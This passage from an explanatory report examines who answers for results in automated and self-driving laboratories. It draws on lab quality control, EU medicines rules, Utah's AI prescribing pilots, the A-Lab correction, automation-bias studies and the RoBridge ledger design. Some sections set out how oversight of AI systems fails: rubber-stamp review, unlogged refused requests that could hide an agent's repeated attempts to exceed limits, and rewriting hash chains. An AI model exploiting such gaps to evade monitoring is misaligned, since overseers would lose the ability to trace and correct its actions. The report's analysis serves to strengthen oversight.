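Under the first rule, a laboratory that made 60 such checks a day would have about five false alarms, and staff might get used to repeating the controls until they passed. If the analyser had shifted by 2 SD, allowing one repeat would raise the chance of accepting the run from 25 to 44 per cent. The record should therefore include failed controls as well as passed ones.

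Staff in a clinical laboratory may not report patients' results until the controls meet the laboratory's criteria. After a failure, they must also reconsider the results obtained since the last acceptable run, because the fault could have begun any time after that run. A self-driving laboratory could use the same rule. If a temperature sensor failed its Friday check, the operator would have to re-examine every run since the sensor last passed, including those that other operators had already signed.

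#### Results that software releases

Controls test the analyser and its chemicals, but they cannot detect a mislabelled tube. To look for that error, the laboratory has to check the patient's own result, for example by comparing it with the previous one.

Software now does much of this work and releases many routine results without human review, a practice called autoverification. A rule might release a potassium result if the controls passed, the analyser gave no warning, and the value is within a set range and close enough to the patient's previous result. The software holds any other result for staff to review. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits many American laboratories, requires the director or a delegate to approve the practice in writing. The laboratory must test the rules before using them and after any change that could affect them, record which results the software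 released, and be able to suspend automatic release quickly.

Like a project lead who approves a campaign, the director signs off on the rules rather than on each result. If a wrong result reaches a doctor because the permitted range was too wide, the director has to explain the range. A technician who releases a wrong result that the software had held has to explain that decision.

### The Qualified Person in medicines manufacture

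The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires a "Qualified Person" to certify in a register that the manufacturer made and checked each batch of medicine in line with the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation (its licence for sale). Inspectors must be able to see the register for at least five years. Until a Qualified Person certifies a batch, it stays at the factory or travels under quarantine to another approved site.

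One person could hardly check everything behind that certificate. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), which explains how to apply the rules, lists 21 matters the Qualified Person is responsible for, from supplier audits to investigations of odd test results, but trained staff or outside firms may do the work on all of them. The Qualified Person must personally ensure only that the manufacturer's licence allows the certification, that the company has met any additional national requirements, and that the register contains an entry. *Batch Records* points out that the EU rules require each batch's records to be available but do not oblige the Qualified Person to read them.

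A Qualified Person who signs is therefore saying something like "I have good reason to trust the people and procedures that made and checked this batch." The European Commission expects them to have continuing assurance that this trust is justified, and to know in detail the steps they take responsibility for. If several Qualified Persons share a batch, they must agree in writing who is responsible for what, including who assesses departures from the approved process. A Qualified Person may certify a batch after an unexpected departure only if the product meets its registered specifications and a risk assessment shows that the departure's effect is negligible.

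The company that holds the marketing authorisation keeps ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy. But EU countries may also suspend a Qualified Person who faces disciplinary proceedings. The proposed American drone rule has no equivalent provision for a careless operations supervisor.

This arrangement could suit an autonomous system that produces more records than anyone can read, as long as the signer also tests the system. The signer could, for example, pick a few runs at random each week and trace each one from the raw data to the reported result.

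### Europe's draft rules on AI in manufacturing

European regulators are also preparing guidance on using AI to make medicines. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft, covers AI models whose output directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. (PIC/S, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, is an association of medicines inspectorates.) For these critical uses, the draft allows only models that do not learn while in use and that always give the same output for the same input, which excludes generative AI, including large language models. In less critical work, manufacturers may use generative AI if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its output is suitable.

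Under the draft, a manufacturer may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then document the operator's responsibilities, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process". For a critical process, every output may need review. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer needs to know how well its staff did the job before.

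Reducing testing is unwise if the operator cannot see the errors it would have found. The consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing faults, and its quality team approved each rating. Each one looked reasonable, but when Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings, they found that the tool had rated every fault from one site low or medium. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. The tool gave faults lower ratings when the reports lacked words such as "sterile", and some of those faults should have been rated high risk.

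The approvers judged one rating at a time, so reading each one more slowly might not have helped. The client needed someone to review the ratings as a group, and someone to ask whether the tool suited a packaging site. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on.

Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026. It had attracted about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting gave early 2027 as the expected publication date. EMA is reconsidering the draft's exclusion of generative AI. The agency said in *Good manufacturing practice*, its announcement of a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, that the consultation had suggested support for allowing it. EMA asked experts how much human oversight a manufacturer would still need if it added automatic safeguards,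 and whether some decisions were so critical that no combination of the two would be enough.

### How many faults a check can catch

Suppose an operator checks 200 runs in a shift, 1 per cent of the runs are faulty, and the operator catches 70 per cent of the faults. On average, two runs per shift are faulty and the operator passes 0.6 of them, or about three every five shifts. The effect of adding a second person depends on how that person works.

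| Arrangement | Faulty runs passed per shift |
|---|---|
| One operator | 0.6 |
| A second person checks every run independently | 0.18 |
| A second person checks half the runs independently and copies the first verdict on the rest | 0.39 |
| A second person always follows the first | 0.6 |

The second row is based on the second person catching 70 per cent of whatever the first one missed, which is optimistic if some faults are hard for anyone to see. Two people who read the same summary screen will both miss a fault that the software left out of it. To make the second check more independent, the laboratory could have the second person examine the raw data before seeing the first verdict, or use a different instrument. The arrangement in the last row takes another person's time and catches no additional faults, yet on paper it looks the same as the other arrangement with two full sets of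 signatures.

An eight-hour shift also allows only 2.4 minutes for each of 200 runs, without any breaks. If the operator wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good runs, that adds about ten false alarms to the 1.4 real faults, so about one flagged run in eight is faulty. An operator could then easily start to dismiss the flags.

The figure of 70 per cent is an assumption, and a laboratory can find its own figure only by testing its checkers. CLIA's version of this is proficiency testing, in which an outside organisation sends the laboratory samples whose values the staff do not know, usually five at a time, three times a year. Staff must handle these samples like patients' samples, but they generally know which are the test samples, so the results may overstate their usual accuracy.

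A self-driving laboratory could measure how often an operator catches faulty runs by putting simulated ones into the operator's ordinary queue. It would need many of them, because an operator who caught 14 out of 20 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent.

### Reducing review in stages

Checking every decision is expensive, so an institution may want to check less as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with an AI from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot began in October 2026 and will last one year. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

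In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review), Bruce (2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

The physician does a different job at each stage. In the first, they can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, they may find the mistake only after the patient has started using the cream, but they can still contact the patient. In the third, they never see most prescriptions, and they review a sample mainly to check whether the AI is performing well overall.

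Even if the physicians noticed every error, 500 correct prescriptions in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate was below about 0.6 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for clean runs. A weekly sample is even less likely to catch rare mistakes. If 1 per cent of prescriptions were wrong and physicians checked 20 a week, they would have only about an 18 per cent chance of seeing an error in a given week.

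Utah already had a pilot with higher stakes, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations.

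Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended six or seven renewals that a physician disagreed with. Physicians also disagree with one another, so these were not necessarily errors. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own, and the state has begun an independent review. Before physicians stop approving renewals in advance, somebody should find out what the disagreements were about, because a missed blood test and a dangerous drug combination would lower the 91 per cent figure equally.

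Reaching the 100th or 250th patient shows only that the AI has handled that many cases. A named person should therefore sign off on each reduction in review, stating what error rate the physicians found and why it is acceptable. That person could then answer for the 501st acne prescription, which a physician may never have seen.

### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab is a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays, and its software uses the results to choose new recipes. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets (71 per cent) in 17 days.

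Crystals scatter X-rays in characteristic patterns, so the A-Lab used machine-learning models to compare each powder's pattern with those of known and predicted compounds and estimate what the powder contained. A second program then refined the match. A run counted as a success if the target compound made up most of the product.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon questioned the A-Lab's results in posts on X (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026, *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*). Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and colleagues then published a reanalysis in *PRX Energy* in 2024. They examined the products one by one and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials.

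One objection was that the automated matching was not yet reliable enough to identify the compounds. The other main objection was that the predictions assumed each element had its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas similar atoms often share positions at random. Many of the supposedly new, ordered compounds were therefore likely to be known, disordered ones. The X-ray patterns of the two can look very similar, so a good match with the predicted compound did not rule out the known one.

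Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that a person could analyse the samples better than the software had, but that the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. About two years after the original paper, *Nature* published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this new analysis. The article is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

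The correction leaves 36 successes out of 57 targets, or 63 per cent, so by the A-Lab team's own analysis the lab was fairly good at making its targets. The critics were right to dispute the more striking claim, that the materials were new.

Software had made the original identifications. The authors adopted them by putting their names to the paper, and the journal's reviewers accepted them. The identifications may well have been good enough for choosing the next recipe, but the authors used them to announce discoveries, which required a stricter check. To establish that a compound was new, someone also had to search the literature, including reports of disordered versions of the compound, because an X-ray pattern cannot show whether another chemist has already made the same material.

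The paper had named authors, so critics knew whom to question, and the authors eventually explained and corrected their claims. But with only 41 successes to examine, they did not need to rely on the software. They could have had a crystallographer sign for each identification before publication and a second person sign for each claim of novelty.

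## Whether operators can control what they answer for

The A-Lab team had the data, training and time to check their results by hand. An operator on a night shift may have none of these. If a laboratory makes that operator answer for every run, the operator's signature adds little protection, and after an accident, people may focus on the operator instead of those who could have prevented it.

### The moral crumple zone

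According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), when an automated system fails, the nearest operator absorbs the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control. This protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it, and it can happen without anyone intending it. The term reverses the idea of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

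One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room showed some water levels only indirectly, and the operators concluded from a misleading reading that there was too much water. They shut off pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident to human error. It later emerged that managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and that workers had orders to test valves in a way that cut corners.

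Elish's other historical case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a co-pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Lowering the nose early enough would have ended the stall. Pilots of highly automated aircraft get little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, so the airline's training and the manufacturer's design also help explain the crash.

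Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she objects that the public account concentrated on them and neglected people with as much control or more. Her criticism would be wrong about a particular accident if the operator could have prevented it and did not do the job, which is why the safety driver's conduct matters so much in the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. It would also be wrong as a general claim if blame usually reached the people with the most control.

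Three Mile Island provides some evidence for the second possibility. The presidential commission criticised the plant's management and called for better control rooms, although it thought the accident would have been minor without human failures. Newspapers put much of the blame on the operators, but the companies behind the plant, not the operators, agreed in 1981 to a $25 million settlement with local residents and businesses. The inquiry into the *Herald of Free Enterprise* also examined failures well beyond those of the crewman who was asleep.

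Elish chose accidents that illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common it is. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Awad, Levine and colleagues, gives the idea limited support. They asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only the human or only the machine had made a mistake, people mostly blamed the one that had. When both had, people blamed the human more. An operator therefore seems most likely to become a crumple zone after doing something wrong, as the night operator did by approving a run without checking it.

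### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or recommends instead of looking for other evidence. It produces omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch four gauges and press a button when they passed points on a map. Half had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention and what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to report six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

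| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not report | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the total score but made the students much worse at catching its failures. This may be an acceptable trade-off for a company that wants good average performance, but it is a poor one if the person is there to catch the failures. Overconfidence in the aid's general reliability does not explain the result, because the students guessed that about 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent.

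In a follow-up experiment by the same research group, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to make either kind of error.

Operators can become worse at checking an automated system the longer they work with it. da Silva and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that when a machine takes over routine work, people are left to watch for rare and serious failures but lose the skills they need to deal with them. A chemist who has not run a reaction by hand for two years may be a weaker safeguard than when the robots arrived.

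### Whether accountability makes people check

If people check poorly because they feel the machine is in charge, expecting to answer for the result might make them check better. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again with students and simulated flights. Some students expected to justify their performance in an interview afterwards, and others did not. The researchers also varied whether students would have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, or something narrower, such as how fast they responded or how well they kept the symbol on the target.

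Students who had to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but accountability for narrower aspects of the task did not have the same benefit. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, adds that accountability also improved overall task performance.

A laboratory could easily make its operators accountable for the wrong thing. If the project lead asks each morning how many runs finished overnight, the operator will expect to answer for speed. The lead could instead pick three approved runs and ask what the operator compared, which would give the operator a reason to make comparisons.

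Professionals may respond less to accountability than students do. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put experienced pilots in a flight simulator and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. However, the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Some pilots also remembered seeing readings that would have supported their decisions but had never appeared, so an operator's honest account can still be false.

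There is little other evidence on accountability and automation. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier experiments, not counting the pilots. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected to be interviewed, and half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts and got different scores, but they did not differ significantly in how ready they felt to justify what they had done, so it is hard to say whether accountability caused the differences.

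Telling people that they are responsible differs from arranging for someone to question them. In *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI's help, one group was told that the decision was their responsibility. They spent an average of 24 seconds on the third level of information about the applicants, compared with 27 seconds for a control group and 36 seconds for people warned that the system made errors. Times varied so much within each group that these differences may mean little, but the results do not suggest that telling people they were responsible made them check more deeply. Similarly, when Srinivasan and colleagues told every AI coder in their teams that it was personally responsible, the safety gap did not close.

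Research on accountability between people suggests why the results differ. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically if they learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to someone who is well informed, whose view they do not know, and who cares how they reached the decision. People who know what the questioner wants to hear tend to say it. A night operator usually knows that the project lead wants the run to finish, so an inspector from outside the project may be a better questioner.

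### People overseeing AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to gain when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better, probably because people who are worse than the AI often overrule it when it is right.

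Those experiments tested systems that are now old, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. The averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. An overseer who slightly lowers the average by rejecting some good runs may still be worth having if they can also recognise and stop the one that would start a fire.

Two experiments from 2025 cast doubt on how often operators would correct a system's mistakes. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people matched photographs of faces with help from a simulated facial recognition system, and most failed to correct it when it was wrong. Compared with their own first answers, its mistakes cut their accuracy by about 31 per cent under low time pressure and by about 45 per cent under medium and high pressure. The difference between the levels was not statistically significant. The system made only two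 errors at each level, so the experiment was a weak test of the effect of time pressure, but people did badly even with the most time.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an automated aid advised participants which way to manoeuvre. They followed the advice 75.3 per cent of the time when it was right and 56.6 per cent when it was wrong, so they noticed some errors, but not enough of them. Making the aid's workings more transparent did not significantly change how often they followed bad advice.

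In the earlier example of 200 nightly runs, two of them faulty, an operator who did no better would on average pass at least one faulty run and reject about 49 good ones. A laboratory would probably then tell the operator to reject fewer. The tasks are too different for these numbers to be a forecast, but the numbers show why a laboratory should measure its own operators' accuracy before relying on their judgment.

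*AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, describes its author's research on people whose AI gave them direct answers. They relied on it more over time, and when it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at spotting even obvious errors. The same error-free runs that support giving a system more autonomy may therefore lead its operator to stop checking for errors.

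### Workers who explain an AI's decisions

Experiments like these usually treat the person as a checker who could have caught the mistake, but some workers do not have that role. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who had used an AI system at work for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs where software scheduled or guided the work.

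The doctors used the AI as an assistant and kept the final decision. One radiologist wanted the AI to warn users when the quality of a scan, such as the thickness of its slices, made the AI's reading unreliable. Such a warning would be more useful than a general statement of confidence because it would tell the doctor where to look.

Software approved or refused loans, and the bankers had to explain the outcome to customers. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one said. Another could not explain why only one of two friends in very similar circumstances got a loan. Two branch managers recalled bankruptcies that followed medical costs or natural disasters, which the software seemed not to take into account. They had few ways to add that context or change the result. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record", and they call the mismatch between what workers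 answer for and what they decide an "accountability-authority asymmetry".

In the third group, people could depart from the software's recommendation but had to justify doing so. A recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending." The director has formal authority to disagree, but agreeing with a bad recommendation takes no effort, while rejecting it means an argument with colleagues. An operator who has to write a report for every rejected run, but only click a button to approve one, is in much the same position.

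The interviews cannot show how common any of this is. The sample was small, and the researchers chose the three fields for their contrasts. All the doctors used AI as an assistant and all the bankers used software that made the decision, so the effect of the AI's role is hard to separate from that of the profession. The researchers also heard only from workers, not from the customers or the people who had bought the systems. The findings may not apply to accidents, since taking the blame for an accident is different from facing an angry customer.

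SmarterArticles describes a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology that also found workers defending decisions AI had made. Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić published the study in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2026. If these workers could not keep learning from the people they spoke to, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer.

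A bank can reasonably have a person explain its decisions, as long as it gives that person the reasons. American law already entitles people refused credit to specific reasons, so the bank needs to have them anyway. A loan officer who has the reasons and a way to send unusual cases for review can fairly answer for the quality of the explanation. Whoever chose the software and set its rules remains responsible for the decision itself.

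### The objection to oversight rules

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that an official be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require the official's involvement to be "meaningful". Green first argues that the research gives little reason to think people can do what these policies ask. People often follow an algorithm's bad advice, and their decisions to overrule it are often wrong.

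Second, once the rule exists, an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and reassure the public that an official reviews every decision. The rule then legitimises a system that people cannot oversee, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official. The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one's job?* describes this from inside an office, where the rules may demand oversight while daily routines push staff to agree with the tool to seem diligent and efficient.

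Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting it, show with evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. An agency that could not meet these requirements could not use the algorithm.

Defenders of oversight reply that it works under certain conditions. Sterz, Baum and colleagues name four in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). The overseer needs enough power to affect what the system does, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. A tired operator may lack self-control, and one whose bonus depends on finished runs may lack suitable intentions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards so that users understand a system's limits. It also warns that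 interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

Skitka's experiment supports part of this reply. Students without the aid missed, on average, only 0.18 of the six critical events, so the events were easy enough to see. Students with the aid had the same gauges but failed because they had come to depend on prompts. A laboratory might reduce this problem by requiring operators to record their own reading of a run before they see the software's assessment.

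Both sides can therefore agree that a company should test whether its overseers can do their job. They disagree about what to do without evidence that they can, and here Green has the better argument, because the possibility that oversight could work under good conditions does not justify letting a laboratory run at night under bad ones.

### The tracing requirement

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two requirements for people to control a system even when nobody directs its individual actions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold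 that person responsible for those effects.

The idea builds on work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A very drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but the driver's responsibility traces back to the choice to drink before driving. Similarly, nobody may be able to stop a reaction once it has overheated, but responsibility can trace back to the person who set the temperature limit.

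The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose that the software supplier knows the planner sometimes proposes dangerous reactions but does not know that this laboratory runs at night, and that the project lead knows who is in charge at night but thinks the planner is safe. Each has only one kind of understanding, so the laboratory fails the tracing test even though it has a named lead and a competent supplier.

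Tracing is also a weak requirement in that one person can satisfy it. If the lead understands both the system and the role, the laboratory passes regardless of what the night operator knows. Passing shows that someone can fairly answer for the system, but it may still be unfair for the laboratory to ask the operator to do so.

### A test for the person on shift

The laboratory can judge whether a particular operator is able to control what they answer for by applying the tracing requirement to that person and checking that they are able to act. The operator needs information and competence to understand the system, and time, authority and means to act on that understanding. They also need to know before the shift what they will answer for.

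Cummings describes two military accidents in which these conditions were not met. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, partly because they believed it was descending towards them when it was climbing. The crew lacked information in a usable form because their display did not show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing, and they had to work it out from successive readings during combat. During the Iraq war, operators of the Patriot missile system had the authority to veto the computer's choice of target, but they had only ten seconds to do so and too little training. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

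The test applies to each duty separately, since an operator may be well equipped to check a run and quite unable to stop one. In the laboratory fire, the night operator had two duties:

| Condition | Checking the run | Stopping it once it overheated |
|---|---|---|
| Information: can they see what separates a safe run from a dangerous one? | They need the planned temperature and the limit, and the evidence for the limit if they are meant to question it | They need a live temperature reading and an alarm |
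| Time: can they understand it before they must act? | With 200 runs in an eight-hour shift, they have 2.4 minutes for each | They need enough warning before the fire starts |
| Competence: do they know what it means and what to do? | Comparing two numbers takes little training, but judging whether a limit is safe takes a chemist | They need recent practice at shutting down a reaction |
| Authority: can they refuse or stop without asking, and without being punished for it? | It depends on how the lead treated earlier refusals | It depends on how the lead treated earlier stops |
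| Means: do the controls work? | They need a way to withhold approval that really prevents the run from starting | The emergency stop was broken |

The operator had a capability gap when the reaction overheated because they couldn't use the broken emergency stop, and the person to question about that is whoever left it broken. The operator can still answer for other actions they could have taken, such as calling the fire service or using a separate power switch they knew how to reach.

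The duty to check the run is less clear. If the operator had 20 runs that night, a clear display and proper training, all five conditions were probably met, and the operator has to explain why they did not do the check. But if the run stayed within the approved limit, a proper check would have passed it too. The operator would then be at fault for recording a check they never did, but not for the fire. An inspector who treated the missing check as the cause of the fire would be making the operator a moral crumple zone.

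Suppose instead that the operator had 200 runs, and that comparing each plan with the limits took six minutes. The work would have taken 20 hours, so no operator could have finished it in one shift. Whoever set the workload should answer for that. The operator could still have left the remaining runs unapproved or marked them "not checked", if the software allowed it and the lead would have accepted it. An operator who had that choice and approved the runs anyway still answers for the false record, but is less to blame if the lead had made clear that the runs had to go ahead.

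A test like this could give anyone an excuse after an accident, since few people have ideal information or unlimited time. The laboratory can reduce that risk by applying the test before the shift. The operator and the lead would go through the five conditions together, and if one was missing, the lead would have to supply it, take over the duty or cancel the runs. An operator who knew about a gap and concealed it could not use it as an excuse later.

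Junior staff may be reluctant to admit they cannot do a job, so the lead should not rely only on what they say. Simulated faulty runs would test whether they can catch errors at the actual pace of work, and an unannounced drill would show whether they can stop a reaction.

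## Records that connect an outcome to a person

An investigator can judge whether an operator had enough information and time only if the laboratory kept evidence of both. To trace an outcome to a person, the investigator needs to know what the system did, which version was running, which operating limits applied, who had given the system permission, who approved or validated the run, and what that person saw when they did so.

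A delegation record states who allowed which person or system to do what, within which limits and until when. Without one, an investigator might know that software heated a reaction to 140 °C but not who had allowed it.

The records also have to describe the situation at the time of the run. If a laboratory lowers its temperature limit the morning after a fire and keeps only the new number, the operator will appear to have approved a run that broke the rules.

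### A laboratory that logs names

In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) connected an AI agent to RoboChem-Flex, a robotic platform that runs light-driven chemical reactions and measures their yield. A researcher set the goals in a chat, and the agent designed the campaign and submitted the experiments. Over five days in July 2026, the best yield rose from 30 to 59 per cent.

A program called RoBridge controls what reaches the robot. It recognises four kinds of actor:

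| Actor | Proof of identity | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, meaning any remote caller | A personal digital key | Request a setup, start and stop campaigns, submit runs, read results |
| Technician | A name and PIN, typed at the robot's own computer | Certify which vials are in the machine, fix a paused run |
| Operator | A personal key with extra rights | Everything an agent may do, and take the platform out of service |
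| System | None, because it is RoBridge itself | Collect results, restart the platform after some faults |

A campaign goes through RoBridge in four steps:

1. The agent fills in a form listing the chemicals, solutions and vials it needs. RoBridge checks the form before it interrupts anyone, and can catch a mistyped chemical registry number.
2. A window opens on the robot's own computer. A technician logs in, corrects the list until it matches the vials in the machine, and certifies it by name. The agent cannot do this because it cannot see the vials.
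3. The agent starts the campaign and submits runs. RoBridge refuses if no technician has certified the vials, if another campaign is active or if a setting is beyond what the hardware allows. It explains each refusal so that the agent can correct the request.
4. RoBridge adds every change in the robot's state to a ledger, with the actor, the action, its details and the time.

Each ledger entry also contains a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. If someone edits an old entry, the codes no longer match, and RoBridge can report where the chain first breaks.

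The ledger should identify, for any measurement, who requested the conditions, who certified the vials and what the platform did by itself. RoBridge records its own restarts under the "system" identity, so they do not appear to be the work of whoever logged in last. Each key belongs to one person, so the laboratory can cancel it without locking out everyone else.

The design still has gaps. A personal key shows whose request it was, but not whether the person or their software sent it. Someone with full control of the computer could alter an entry and recalculate all the later hashes, unless the laboratory regularly sent a copy of the latest hash to an outsider. Möller and colleagues also describe the ledger as a record of state changes. Because a refused request changes nothing, the ledger might not show that an agent had tried ten times to exceed a limit, which a project lead would want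 to know.

The ledger also covers the robot but not the chat where people made many of the decisions. Möller and colleagues published much of that chat, and it contains two examples of how a record can mislead.

The first run failed because the agent had not specified the type of measurement, so the robot used its default instead of the fluorine measurement the researcher wanted. Before the run, the agent had prepared a preview of its request for a colleague in the laboratory to check, but the preview left out the same setting, so the colleague could not have caught the error by reading it. After the failure, the researcher updated the settings file, which then specified the fluorine method. Anyone who read only the new file might conclude that the agent had ignored an instruction. The paper's supporting information lists the fluorine method among the settings the researcher supplied before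 the first experiment, but the chat suggests that it was added later.

Days later, the researcher told the agent to discard seven runs because "the technician said" to. Two had failed, three had yielded nothing, and the other two had yielded 54.5 and 45.8 per cent. Discarding them may well have been right, since the technician had seen the machine. But the message did not name the technician, and the chat contains only the researcher's report of the technician's judgement, whereas RoBridge would have required a personal login to certify a single vial.

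### A laboratory log that traces causes

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a log that would record more about the machines. It would cover six types of event: the system proposes an action, a safety check allows or blocks it, a command goes to a device, the device acknowledges the command, the device completes it, or the system tries to correct a failure. Each entry would include the event's own number and the numbers of the events that led to it.

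Each event also has two times, one from the device and one from the computer running the laboratory. If a heater's clock is 40 seconds slow, the heater could appear to have switched on before anyone approved the run. With both times and the links between events, an investigator could tell whether the planning software proposed something dangerous, the safety check failed to block it, or the device did something else. The log would also keep blocked actions, with the reason and the version of the safety rule that blocked them.

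Neither the basic event format nor the list of minimum fields includes a person's name. The "role" field describes what a device does, such as heating. Another field records that an operator overrode the safety check, but not which operator. The proposal and RoBridge therefore each make up for the other's main weakness. A laboratory could fairly easily combine them by adding a personal identity to the record of every proposal, approval and override.

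Most of this log does not exist yet. Zhang and colleagues have built software that stores commands, device events and raw messages in an ordinary database, but the linked ledger is still a design. RoBridge, however, has recorded a real campaign.

### Signed permission for software agents

A laboratory can check a request against its own list of keys. A chemical supplier that receives an order from the laboratory's AI agent has no such list, so it needs another way to find out whether a person authorised the order.

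*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three digital tokens. The first identifies the person, and the second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The person signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to check whether the person has withdrawn it. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that let people use one account to log in to many websites and give one service access to their data on another.

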